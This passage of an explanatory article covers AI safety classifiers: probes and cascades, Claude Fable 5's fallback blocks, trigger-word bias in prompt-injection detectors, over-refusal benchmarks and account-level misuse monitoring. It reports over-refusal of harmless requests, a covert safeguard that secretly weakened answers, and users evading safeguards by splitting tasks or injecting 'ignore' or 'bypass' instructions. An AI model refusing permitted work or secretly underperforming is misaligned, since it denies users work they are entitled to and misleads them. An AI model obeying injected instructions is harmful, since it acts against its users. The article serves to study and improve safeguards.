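2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers, and another model discards any refusals that slipped in.
3. The developers vary the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, and have a model add simulated attacks.
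4. They mix in a pool of ordinary harmless questions and answers, which they collect from contractors instead of users.
5. They train a language model to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

A language model can write training examples to order, which gets around the shortage of real examples that makes rare harms hard for classifiers to learn. But invented examples may not resemble real requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), Anthropic's follow-up paper, suggests that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

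The rules do their work during training, so after changing them Anthropic's developers have to generate new examples and retrain.

The 2025 design used one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the answer as the model generated it. After each token, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate crossed a threshold. This let users see answers appear word by word.

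A classifier that can stop an answer at any token has many chances to be wrong. If each token of a harmless answer had an independent 0.001% chance of setting off a false alarm, the system would cut short about 1% of 1,000-token answers. Scores for neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the real effect is smaller, but longer answers are still more likely to be cut short by mistake.

### The 2025 results

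Sharma's team tested two versions of the system. To test the first, they invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. The participants had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got the model to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

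The thousands of hours of human testing were done on that prototype, which refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The second version, which did not go through that testing, used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, the guarded model refused more than 95% of attempts to get past its safeguards, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

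### Reading the main model's internal state

Cunningham's team made three changes to this design. The first was to judge each answer together with the question. "Add two spoonfuls and leave it overnight" could come from a bread recipe or from instructions for something dangerous, and a classifier given only the answer can't distinguish the two. The combined version, called an exchange classifier, needed about 50% more computing than the older pair.

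The second change was a cascade, in which a classifier about a third the size of the main one read every exchange and passed roughly 10% of traffic to the larger one. The small classifier still used about 77% of the total compute, so further savings had to come from a first stage that used less.

The third change provided one. As a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers for each token, much like the numbers for "smack" in the dealer and brother sentences. A linear probe converts these numbers to a total, *z*, and then to a score, as the classifier in that example did. Because the main model has already calculated the numbers, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times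 as many.

Training the probe is harder than running it because each label describes a whole exchange, while the probe scores every position in it. A harmful exchange often opens harmlessly, and if training penalized low scores on that opening, the probe would learn to flag innocent text. Cunningham's team therefore weighted each position in proportion to *e*^*z*, where *z* is the probe's score at that position. A position with a *z* of −4 counts about 1/400 as much as one with a *z* of 2, so low scores on a harmless opening add almost nothing to the penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalizes a confident false alarm.

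The team also averaged *z* over 16 tokens during training. Suppose one token has a *z* of 8 and the other 15 have −2. The first token alone would score 0.9997, but the average *z* is about −1.4, which gives a score of 0.20. A keyword tripwire lacks this protection because a single match triggers it.

About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers whose work was not used in training. The probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

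The probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe reads everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The system then combines their totals:

*z* = 0.55 × probe total + 0.45 × classifier total

If the probe's total is 3 and the classifier's is −5, the combined result is −0.6, a score of about 0.35. A negative total from the classifier can therefore outweigh a positive one from the probe. Building a probe requires the model's internal numbers, so a business that only buys access to someone else's model generally can't build one.

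According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 design screens content in two tiers. A fast classifier decides only whether the content is about biology, and a second classifier, which uses more computing, examines whatever the first selects. Judging whether content is about biology is easier than judging whether it is harmful, and a person can check the answer without expertise in weapons. But a topic filter also sends biology students' homework to the second tier, so it saves less computing on a service that many students use.

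### How much the successor improved

Cunningham's team had human testers attack four systems. In the table, a weakness is serious if a single attack got answers to at least six of eight weapons questions, and each of those answers was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
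| Older design, separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline figure is a 40-fold reduction in computing relative to the exchange classifier. Relative to the older design, the reduction is about 29-fold. If the older design adds about 24% to the computing needed to run a model, as Sharma's did, the new one adds less than 1%.

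The fall in refusals is much smaller when measured against the team's own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of requests. The paper instead compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Both intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one.

The evidence for greater robustness is suggestive but weak. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal an average of 3.7 serious weaknesses, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. The questions and rewards also differed between rounds of testing. Still, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours.

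A system that refuses 0.05% of requests can still have very low precision. If it received ten million requests a day, it would refuse 5,000 of them. If one request in 100,000 were dangerous and the system refused all of those, 100 of the 5,000 refusals would be correct, a precision of 2%. The paper doesn't report what share of the refused requests was harmful.

### Claude Fable 5 and the block on biology

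Anthropic accepted far more false positives when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The same underlying model was available to a few vetted organisations as Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards removed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a long document about the models' abilities and risks, Fable 5's new classifiers covered four areas:

- cybersecurity
- biology and chemistry
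- distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers
- the development of frontier AI models

When a classifier fired, users of Anthropic's apps got a notice and an answer from a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Developers using Fable 5 through Anthropic's standard API got a refusal and a reason, unless they had set up this fallback themselves.

Falling back to a weaker answer instead of refusing makes a low threshold easier to justify. If missing a dangerous request is 999 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the best threshold is 0.001, which is the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of both errors. If a weaker answer is only a tenth as bad for the user as a refusal, the threshold falls to about 0.0001.

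But fallback also passes dangerous requests to another model, so it protects people only if that model refuses or can't help much. Opus 4.8 was less capable in biology, and according to Anthropic's system card, all the company's recent frontier models have classifiers against chemical and biological weapons.

Those older classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions about weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it was no longer sure this was enough, because its models had become better at real scientific work and well-resourced groups might try to misuse them. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at a step in designing the viruses that deliver gene therapy. Anthropic therefore sent almost all biology questions to Opus. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release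 by weeks or months.

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback. The rate for biologists could have been much higher. If 3% of sessions were about biology and every one of them fell back, the overall figure could still be below 5%.

The blocking became a running joke. *'Access versus catastrophe'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one observer's quip that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Such a block would have been correct under the launch rules, which covered almost all of biology. Broad blocking therefore doesn't show that the classifier responds only to trigger words. Flagging a film review for saying that the trailer "went viral" would be better evidence of that bias.

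### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Users were notified when three of the four new safeguards were triggered, but not when the fourth, on frontier AI development, was. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Fable 5 would still answer requests on that subject but make its answers less useful. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

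AI researchers and policy experts objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, said the restriction made Anthropic look "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". By the next day Anthropic had apologised and decided to make the safeguard visible, and on 11 June it revised the system card to say these requests would also fall back to an Opus model. A spokesperson warned users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers, but did not say how many.

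Secrecy makes the screen harder to evade, because people who can see that they were blocked know to change their wording. The visible version may therefore need to block more borderline requests to be equally hard to evade. That would fit the warning about false positives, though the spokesperson didn't give this explanation.

Secrecy does more harm with an AI model than with most filters, because a researcher who gets a deliberately weak answer may take it for the model's best effort and abandon a good idea or publish a false result. The researcher also can't complain about a false alarm they never learn of, just as the people whose emails Germany's intelligence service searched couldn't. At a rate of 0.03%, ten million requests would produce 3,000 secretly weakened answers, and the company would have to find the false alarms among them without users' help.

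### Narrowing the block

Fable 5 had been available for three days when the US government imposed export controls on it, after Amazon researchers reported a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and a second model for everyone, then restored Fable 5 on 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

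The same announcement explains why Fable 5's classifiers flagged so many harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. An evasion that gets only requests within the margin past the classifiers does little damage. Anthropic put the Amazon finding in this category because less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities.

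The company began to narrow the margin for biology on 7 August. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

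In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. If the new classifier still catches everything Anthropic wants to block, at least that share of the fallbacks at launch were harmless by the new rules.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September 2026 announcement of the next model, describes the 85% differently, as the drop in how often the safeguards fired on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. This narrower claim doesn't show what share of all the launch fallbacks was harmless. A builder who publishes such a percentage should say which requests it covers.

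Fable 5.1 still sent requests for life sciences research and development to Opus models, while a small number of vetted scientists could use Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60% less often in sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of that drop came from a rule change that let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. Allowing more requests reduces flags even if the classifier is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

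Anthropic's benchmark results give a rough idea of how much the remaining fallbacks reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two are the same model with different safeguards, so fallbacks to a weaker model probably account for much of the gap.

### What Anthropic has published about missed harm

The August announcement reports an 85% fall in fallbacks but gives no figure for the harmful requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic says only that it checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Readers can't tell how much of the fall came from better accuracy and how much from a higher threshold, which would also let more harmful requests through. Running the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests would answer this, and a company could publish the two recall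 figures without revealing the requests.

Anthropic published more about cybersecurity. An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests, including those using publicly known ways of getting past safeguards. The launch announcement omits the number of requests. Zero failures in 30 requests would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 10%, while zero failures in 3,000 would be consistent with a rate of up to 0.1%. An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours.

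All these figures come from tests. To estimate misses in real use, a company has to search the traffic its classifiers cleared. Anthropic made this possible at launch by requiring all traffic to Mythos-class models to be stored for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and reduce false positives. It later relaxed the requirement for eligible business customers, who wanted more privacy. Misses in their traffic will be harder for Anthropic to find, although it plans a system that detects misuse while keeping the data in the customers' own cloud storage.

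### Traffic that the classifiers never read

Screening can catch harmful requests only in the traffic it covers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on 14 August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

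The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so finding a dangerous exchange later required going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of these vendors couldn't have screened out people seeking to make known weapons.

Anthropic later had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing, leaving 62, or fewer than one in two million exchanges. That rate is reassuring, but the review would have missed any high-risk transcript that Sonnet 5 didn't recognise.

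Classifier tests can't detect harmful requests that reach the model by a route the classifier doesn't cover. If a classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests it screens but a fifth of all harmful requests bypass it, overall recall is 76%. Someone who knows about the uncovered route can send every request that way, and the classifier will catch none of them. In the extreme case, a thief copies the model and runs it without any classifiers. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 says a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting access to the unguarded model's biological abilities, for example by stealing it.

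Smaller failures can come from the software around a classifier. During the 2025 tests, a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the classifier had correctly flagged it, which made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

A developer can check for gaps in screening by listing every route to the model, including staff tools, contractors' platforms and each API. An automated program can then send each route a daily test message that is harmless but that the classifier is set to flag. If the message gets an ordinary answer or isn't logged, screening on that route isn't working.

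## Checking whether a classifier has only learned the words

Twitch's AutoMod uses machine learning, yet it behaved much like a word list. Trigger-word bias is a trained classifier's tendency to flag harmless text because it contains words common in harmful examples. Much of the research on it concerns prompt injection detectors. Prompt injection is an attack that plants instructions in text an AI model will read, such as an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. These attacks often tell the model to "ignore" its earlier instructions or "bypass" a rule, and programmers also use both words every day.

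### How training creates the habit

Suppose a developer trains a detector on 10,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless messages, and "ignore" appears in 3,000 of the attacks but only 30 of the harmless messages. A large weight on "ignore" classifies those 3,000 attacks correctly and misclassifies only the 30 harmless messages. The rest of the wording in those attacks can then reduce the error only slightly, so training does little to teach the detector the difference between an order to ignore a rule and a question about ignoring a warning.

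In this training data, 99% of the messages that contain "ignore" are attacks. In a million real messages with 100 attacks, if the word were as common within each class as it is in training, "ignore" would appear in 30 attacks and about 3,000 harmless messages, so only 1% of the messages containing it would be attacks. Testing the detector on held-out examples from the same collection won't reveal the problem, because the word predicts the label just as well there.

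*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) gives the example of someone asking whether they can ignore a warning in their code. ProtectAI v2, a free detector, classified the question as an attack and gave "ignore" far more attention than any other word. Attention is only a hint about what caused the verdict, and changing the word is a more direct test.

### Matched pairs for a suspect word

The tester first needs a list of suspect words. If they have the training data, they can look for words that rank much higher by frequency in the harmful examples than in the harmless ones. Without that data, they can run the detector on every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so every flag is a mistake. Li and Liu used both methods. The second can miss words that cause false flags only in combination.

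The tester then writes pairs of harmless messages that differ only in the suspect word, such as "How do I bypass the intro video?" and "How do I skip the intro video?" Suppose 200 such pairs give these results:

| | "Skip" version flagged | "Skip" version passed |
|---|---|---|
| "Bypass" version flagged | 4 | 42 |
| "Bypass" version passed | 2 | 152 |

The false-positive rate is 23% with "bypass" (46 of 200) and 3% without it (6 of 200). Only the pairs with different verdicts affect the gap. If *b* and *c* are the two kinds of mismatch, 42 and 2, and *n* is the number of pairs, the 95% margin of error is:

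1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

That comes to about 6 percentage points, so the word raises the false-positive rate by somewhere between 14 and 26 points.

The harm from this bias depends on how common the word is. If 2% of a million harmless messages contain "bypass", the bias adds about 4,000 false alarms to the 30,000 that the detector would raise anyway. On a programmers' forum where 30% contain it, the bias adds 60,000. Both estimates assume that the test sentences resemble real messages.

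The detector might also react to any unusual word, so *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third version of each message, with a random technical term of similar length in place of the trigger word. A tester should also reword harmful messages to remove the suspect words. If recall falls sharply, the detector was relying on those words to catch attacks.

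### Prompt-injection detectors

Li and Liu built a public test set called NotInject from 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini wrote its 339 harmless sentences, and people checked them. A third of the sentences contain one trigger word, a third contain two and a third contain three. The table shows several systems' 2024 results on NotInject, on ordinary harmless prompts and on attacks.

| System | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks caught |
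|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |

Prompt Guard flagged nearly three quarters of ordinary prompts, so its 99.1% mostly reflects a tendency to flag almost everything rather than extreme trigger-word bias. Llama Guard 3 had nearly the opposite problem. It did best on NotInject, which contains no attacks, partly because it flagged so little.

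NotInject does not include versions of its sentences without the trigger words. Li and colleagues created these versions for the 113 sentences that contain three trigger words each by removing those words.

| Detector | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

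The trigger words accounted for more than half of ProtectAI v2's false alarms and nearly all of Prompt Guard 2's, though Prompt Guard 2 raised few. They made almost no difference to Deepset, which flagged the sentences with or without them. Li and colleagues report that a single trigger word can increase false refusals by up to 50%, but that figure seems to come from comparing these sentences, which have three trigger words each, with a different set of ordinary prompts. In the matched comparison, the largest effect was 30 percentage points.

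Lakera Guard wrongly flagged 42 of all 339 sentences in the 2024 study, but in the later one it wrongly flagged 66 of just the 113 sentences with three trigger words. Either the commercial service changed or the two teams ran it differently. Customers of such a service have reason to rerun the test from time to time.

### Defences that retrain the main model

Developers can also train the main model to resist injected instructions, with no separate detector. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested two such methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on inputs that included 61 harmless technical texts containing words like "ignore", "override" and "bypass". About half of these texts dealt with security, such as advice on bypassing certificate checks during software development.

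| Method and model | General texts refused | Security texts refused |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama 3 | 21 of 30 (70%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |
| SecAlign, Llama 3 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 14 of 31 (45%) |
| SecAlign, Mistral | 2 of 30 (7%) | 20 of 31 (65%) |

StruQ refused these texts at the same rate whatever the subject. SecAlign, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, still refused in response to trigger words, but mostly when they appeared alongside security vocabulary. Testing it on single words could easily miss this habit.

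These percentages don't measure how often the defences refuse harmless text in general, because Li and Zhao chose the 61 texts to show a specific failure, where the original model answers and a defended one refuses. In the test by Li and colleagues, the StruQ version of Llama 3 refused only 12.4% of the sentences with three trigger words, compared with 7.1% for the undefended model.

Li and Zhao's test also had no matching texts without the trigger words. SecAlign's Llama 3 refused 47% of ordinary tasks at the first step, before it had read any outside text, so some of its refusals may have had nothing to do with words like "bypass". The gap between the general and security texts is harder to explain that way, so it is the more convincing result.

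A model can also react to where text appears. Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt, and StruQ's Llama 3 refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Injected instructions often come late in a prompt, so position may predict the label in training much as the word "ignore" does. A tester can check for this by putting the same harmless text at different positions in the prompt.

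### Chat models and XSTest

XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, applies the idea behind HateCheck to chat models that refuse requests. It has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of asking how to "kill a process", which means stopping a computer program.

Scoring the answers by searching for phrases like "I cannot" would make the test a keyword tripwire too, and it would miss a polite refusal that changes the subject. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) avoids this by having GPT-4o read each answer. One model in that study, trained to give a fixed refusal, refused 9.2% of the harmless prompts and 76% of the unsafe ones.

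*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight chat models. On XSTest's harmless prompts, which are written to sound risky, Llama 3 8B refused 4.22% and Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.44%. Llama 3 8B refused 11.12% of the prompts in OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts that sound risky. Both models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026.

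Across the 21 models, the rate of needless refusals had almost no correlation with the rate of harmful answers (*r* = −0.03), so builders can't assume that a model that refuses often is safe. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts but gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones.

A good XSTest score doesn't rule out trigger-word bias. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared guard models, which are classifiers that screen an AI model's prompts and answers. WildGuard had the best F1 on XSTest's prompts, at 94.6%, but it wrongly flagged 23% of the prompts in PHTest, a set of harmless questions such as how to kill a mosquito. On NotInject, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian all raised more false alarms as the number of trigger words grew.

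### Do guard models agree with a blocklist?

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) audited three guard models and four training-data filters on web sentences that mention people's gender or origin. One filter was the list of mostly sexual words that C4's creators had used. The table shows each guard model's agreement with that list as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement.

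| Guard model | Kappa with the word list |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.249 |
| MD-Judge | 0.498 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.504 |

For comparison, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.604 with each other, and Llama Guard's kappa with either was at most 0.340. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard therefore agreed more with a crude word list than with Llama Guard. All three models agreed only weakly with a second list, made up of slurs.

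This much agreement doesn't prove that the guard models rely on the listed words, because harmful text often contains them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences are harmful, and a list flags 55 of those and 45 harmless ones. A perfect classifier would agree with the list on 910 sentences. They would agree on 820 by chance, so kappa would be (910 − 820) ÷ (1,000 − 820), or 0.5, the same as for MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard.

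The guard models also responded to more than the listed words. They flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of the 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. More than two thirds of Llama Guard's flags in that group were for intellectual property or privacy, which a list of sexual words can't detect.

The audit's results for particular groups are ambiguous in the same way. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mention Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. But the word list flagged 99.3% of the same sentences, so nearly all must have contained a listed word. Many may have come from pornographic advertising, in which case Llama Guard could have been reacting to the subject rather than the nationality. Changing only the nationality in each sentence would help show which.

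Human judgements are stronger evidence of a problem. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that a guard model flagged. This figure isn't a false-positive rate, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and they asked whether to remove a document, not whether a chatbot should discuss it. A tester could measure how much the guard models rely on the list by taking harmless sentences that contain a listed word, replacing the word with a neutral one, and running the models again.

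### Retraining with harmless look-alikes

The most direct remedy is to add harmless examples that contain the trigger words to the training data, so the words no longer predict the label. Li and Liu did this for their detector, InjecGuard, later renamed PIGuard. They found the words it flagged even in isolation, had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing them, and retrained the detector from scratch. The table compares the retrained detector with other versions.

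| Training | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Basic examples | 24.8% | 70.2% |
| With 435 extra examples in formats such as email and tables | 35.7% | 76.0% |
| The same, plus a standard method for discouraging shortcuts | 13.3% | 65.5% |
| The same extra examples, plus 1,000 harmless sentences | 12.7% | 77.4% |

The extra examples raised recall but made trigger-word bias worse. The standard method cut the false alarms but lowered recall by about ten points, while training on the harmless sentences cut them just as much and raised recall slightly. Li and Liu had to retrain the detector from scratch to get this result. When they only continued training the existing one on the new sentences, it still flagged 31.9% of NotInject.

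The improvement may not carry over fully to real messages, since GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new training sentences and NotInject. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested PIGuard in AgentDojo, a simulation, on text that an AI agent receives from its tools, such as bank records and calendar entries. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless outputs, enough to block 59.8% of the tasks. One flagged output was a short confirmation that a password had been updated.

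The format of the text caused some of the false positives. In a related test, removing the field names from the records cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and left recall almost unchanged. The change is simple, but it didn't make PIGuard a good detector for agents. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, it caught only 3% of the attacks.

Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on text resembling tool outputs, caught 82.2% of AgentDojo's attacks at the same false-positive rate, although Liu found none of AgentDojo's attack templates in the public data used to train it. Training examples need to match both the format and the vocabulary of the text the detector will screen.

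Retraining can also create a new shortcut. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports that training Prompt Guard 2 further on attacks hidden in several kinds of text raised its recall on attacks hidden in Wikipedia articles. But its false-positive rate on harmless Wikipedia text also rose, from 0% to 47%, while the rate on every other kind of text stayed at or below 3%. An average over all the sources would have made this failure look much smaller.

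### Changing the rules or the model

If a classifier learns from written rules, its developer can rewrite the rules to describe more harmless uses. Anthropic did this for Fable 5's biology classifier, which sharply reduced fallbacks, but the company didn't publish how much recall fell.

Lek and colleagues' guard model, LLaDA-Guard, hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. It picks the label under which it predicts the hidden words better. Graham's spam filter made a similar comparison using word counts. Because LLaDA-Guard's score depends on words throughout the text, one alarming phrase should have less influence.

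LLaDA-Guard flagged nothing in NotInject and 12.1% of PHTest. Its PHTest rate was about half of WildGuard's, and its average F1 on other tests was almost the same. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 5.2% of PHTest but had a lower average F1. LLaDA-Guard's main drawback is the computation it needs, because it normally processes each text six times, using three partly hidden copies for each of the two labels.

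A larger model that reasons before it answers can also help. GPT-5 cleared nearly all the harmless tweets in the "smack" test, which was in effect a trigger-word test. But size alone doesn't guarantee better results. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had a lower false-positive rate than the 1-billion version on one test (2% against 9%), but it missed more harmful text (43% against 32%). It also took three times as long, at 63 milliseconds per text.

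Specialised detectors can still beat much larger models. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), the specialised detector BrowseSafe-Guard had a higher F1 than GPT-6 Astra on web pages with hidden instructions. Liu also gave two general models of 7 and 8 billion parameters the user's request along with each tool output. The models caught 54–78% of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, fewer than the best specialised detectors. Liu had them answer yes or no without reasoning first, so a model that reasons might do better.

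In Li and Liu's 2024 test, GPT-4o took about 7.9 seconds per text and PIGuard took 15 milliseconds. If a cascade's fast detector flags 5% of messages and the slow model reads only those, the average wait is about 0.4 seconds. The slow model can then clear a harmless question about bypassing an intro video, but the cascade's recall can't exceed the fast detector's.

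## Judging the account as well as the message

A classifier with no trigger-word bias would still fail on some dual-use requests, because the text alone isn't enough to tell whether they're harmful. A vaccine researcher and an attacker can both ask how to grow the same virus. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

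Suppose 1,000 people send the same question about a virus, and one of them wants to hurt others. Even a perfect text filter has to treat them all alike. It can block all 1,000, with a precision of 0.1%, or allow them all and miss the attacker.

Facts about the sender can change those odds. If attackers are 50 times as likely as researchers to hide their location, the odds that a sender with a hidden location is an attacker rise from 1:999 to 50:999, or about 5%. A second, independent sign that is 20 times as common among attackers would raise the probability to about 50%. But real signs are often not independent. A scientist in a country that an AI company doesn't serve may hide their location, use a throwaway email address and buy access from a reseller, all just to reach the model, so once the company knows one of these facts, the others add little evidence.

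### What an account can reveal

Email providers judge a domain by its past behaviour, and the BND searches for known phone numbers. An AI company can also study what an account does over weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse that the company had disrupted since December 2025, including several cases that single messages would not have revealed.

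Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building malware, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into small tasks across later sessions. In another case, a Russian buyer's price enquiries and supplier searches each looked routine, but the buyer also used the same account to write briefings that described a plan to evade European trade controls. A monitor that reads an account's sessions together is more likely to detect this kind of misuse.

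Links between accounts are useful when one operator controls many of them. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group in Russia that was writing software for attack drones, though eight of the accounts had done only ordinary freelance work. Banning all nine makes sense if the same people control them, but a shared network address can also connect strangers who use the same office or reseller.

A stated purpose is easy to invent, so it is most useful when the company can check it against other information. One user claimed to be an equipment manufacturer in the US defence sector, but Anthropic concluded that the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer.

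### Five biology cases

Anthropic's report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons.

| Work | Message classifier | What the account showed |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application to alter the chikungunya virus, including how easily it spreads | Blocked it | The work was planned for a military institute, and the request came through a platform that hid its users' location |
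| Planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Blocked such work on stronger models, so the researcher used the weakest ones | Hidden location, anonymous email address, thousands of messages over several weeks |
| Grant application on how relatives of smallpox evade the immune system | Allowed it | A reseller was sharing the account among more than a dozen customers |
| Collection of venom toxins and software to optimise them, mainly for new medicines | Mostly allowed it | State-supported research in a country Anthropic doesn't serve |
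| Redesigning toxins by computer | Mostly allowed it | A national research programme, and instructions to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports |

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It says that in highly technical dual-use work, it is "not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user". It banned the accounts in the last two cases for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude, which is much easier to establish than a plan to build a weapon. Outsiders can't check its judgement because it withheld the names of the institutions, countries and most of the biological agents, partly to protect the scientists.

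The company also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. An alarm for every such institution would therefore have been wrong more than half the time, even if flagging dual-use research counted as correct.

The cases are weaker evidence for account monitoring than they first appear. The chikungunya investigation began because the message classifier had blocked a request. The last three cases got through because that classifier was meant to stop novices from making known weapons, and these cases involved different work. A broader classifier, like the one that sends Fable 5's virology and toxicology questions to a weaker model, would probably have caught all five, but it would also have caught honest virologists. Account evidence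 mainly adds precision here, because it lets a company lift a broad block for people it has reason to trust.

### Verified access for security work

Companies now do this through verified-access programmes, which relax some safeguards for people who pass a check. By May 2025 Anthropic was already exempting some users from its weapons classifiers after manually vetting their organisation's legitimacy, compliance and information security.

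The best-documented programme is for cybersecurity. Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, because finding a vulnerability helps both the person who fixes it and the person who exploits it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (6 October 2026) introduced three levels of access. The details below come from the company's guide, *Cyber Verification Program*. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

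| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
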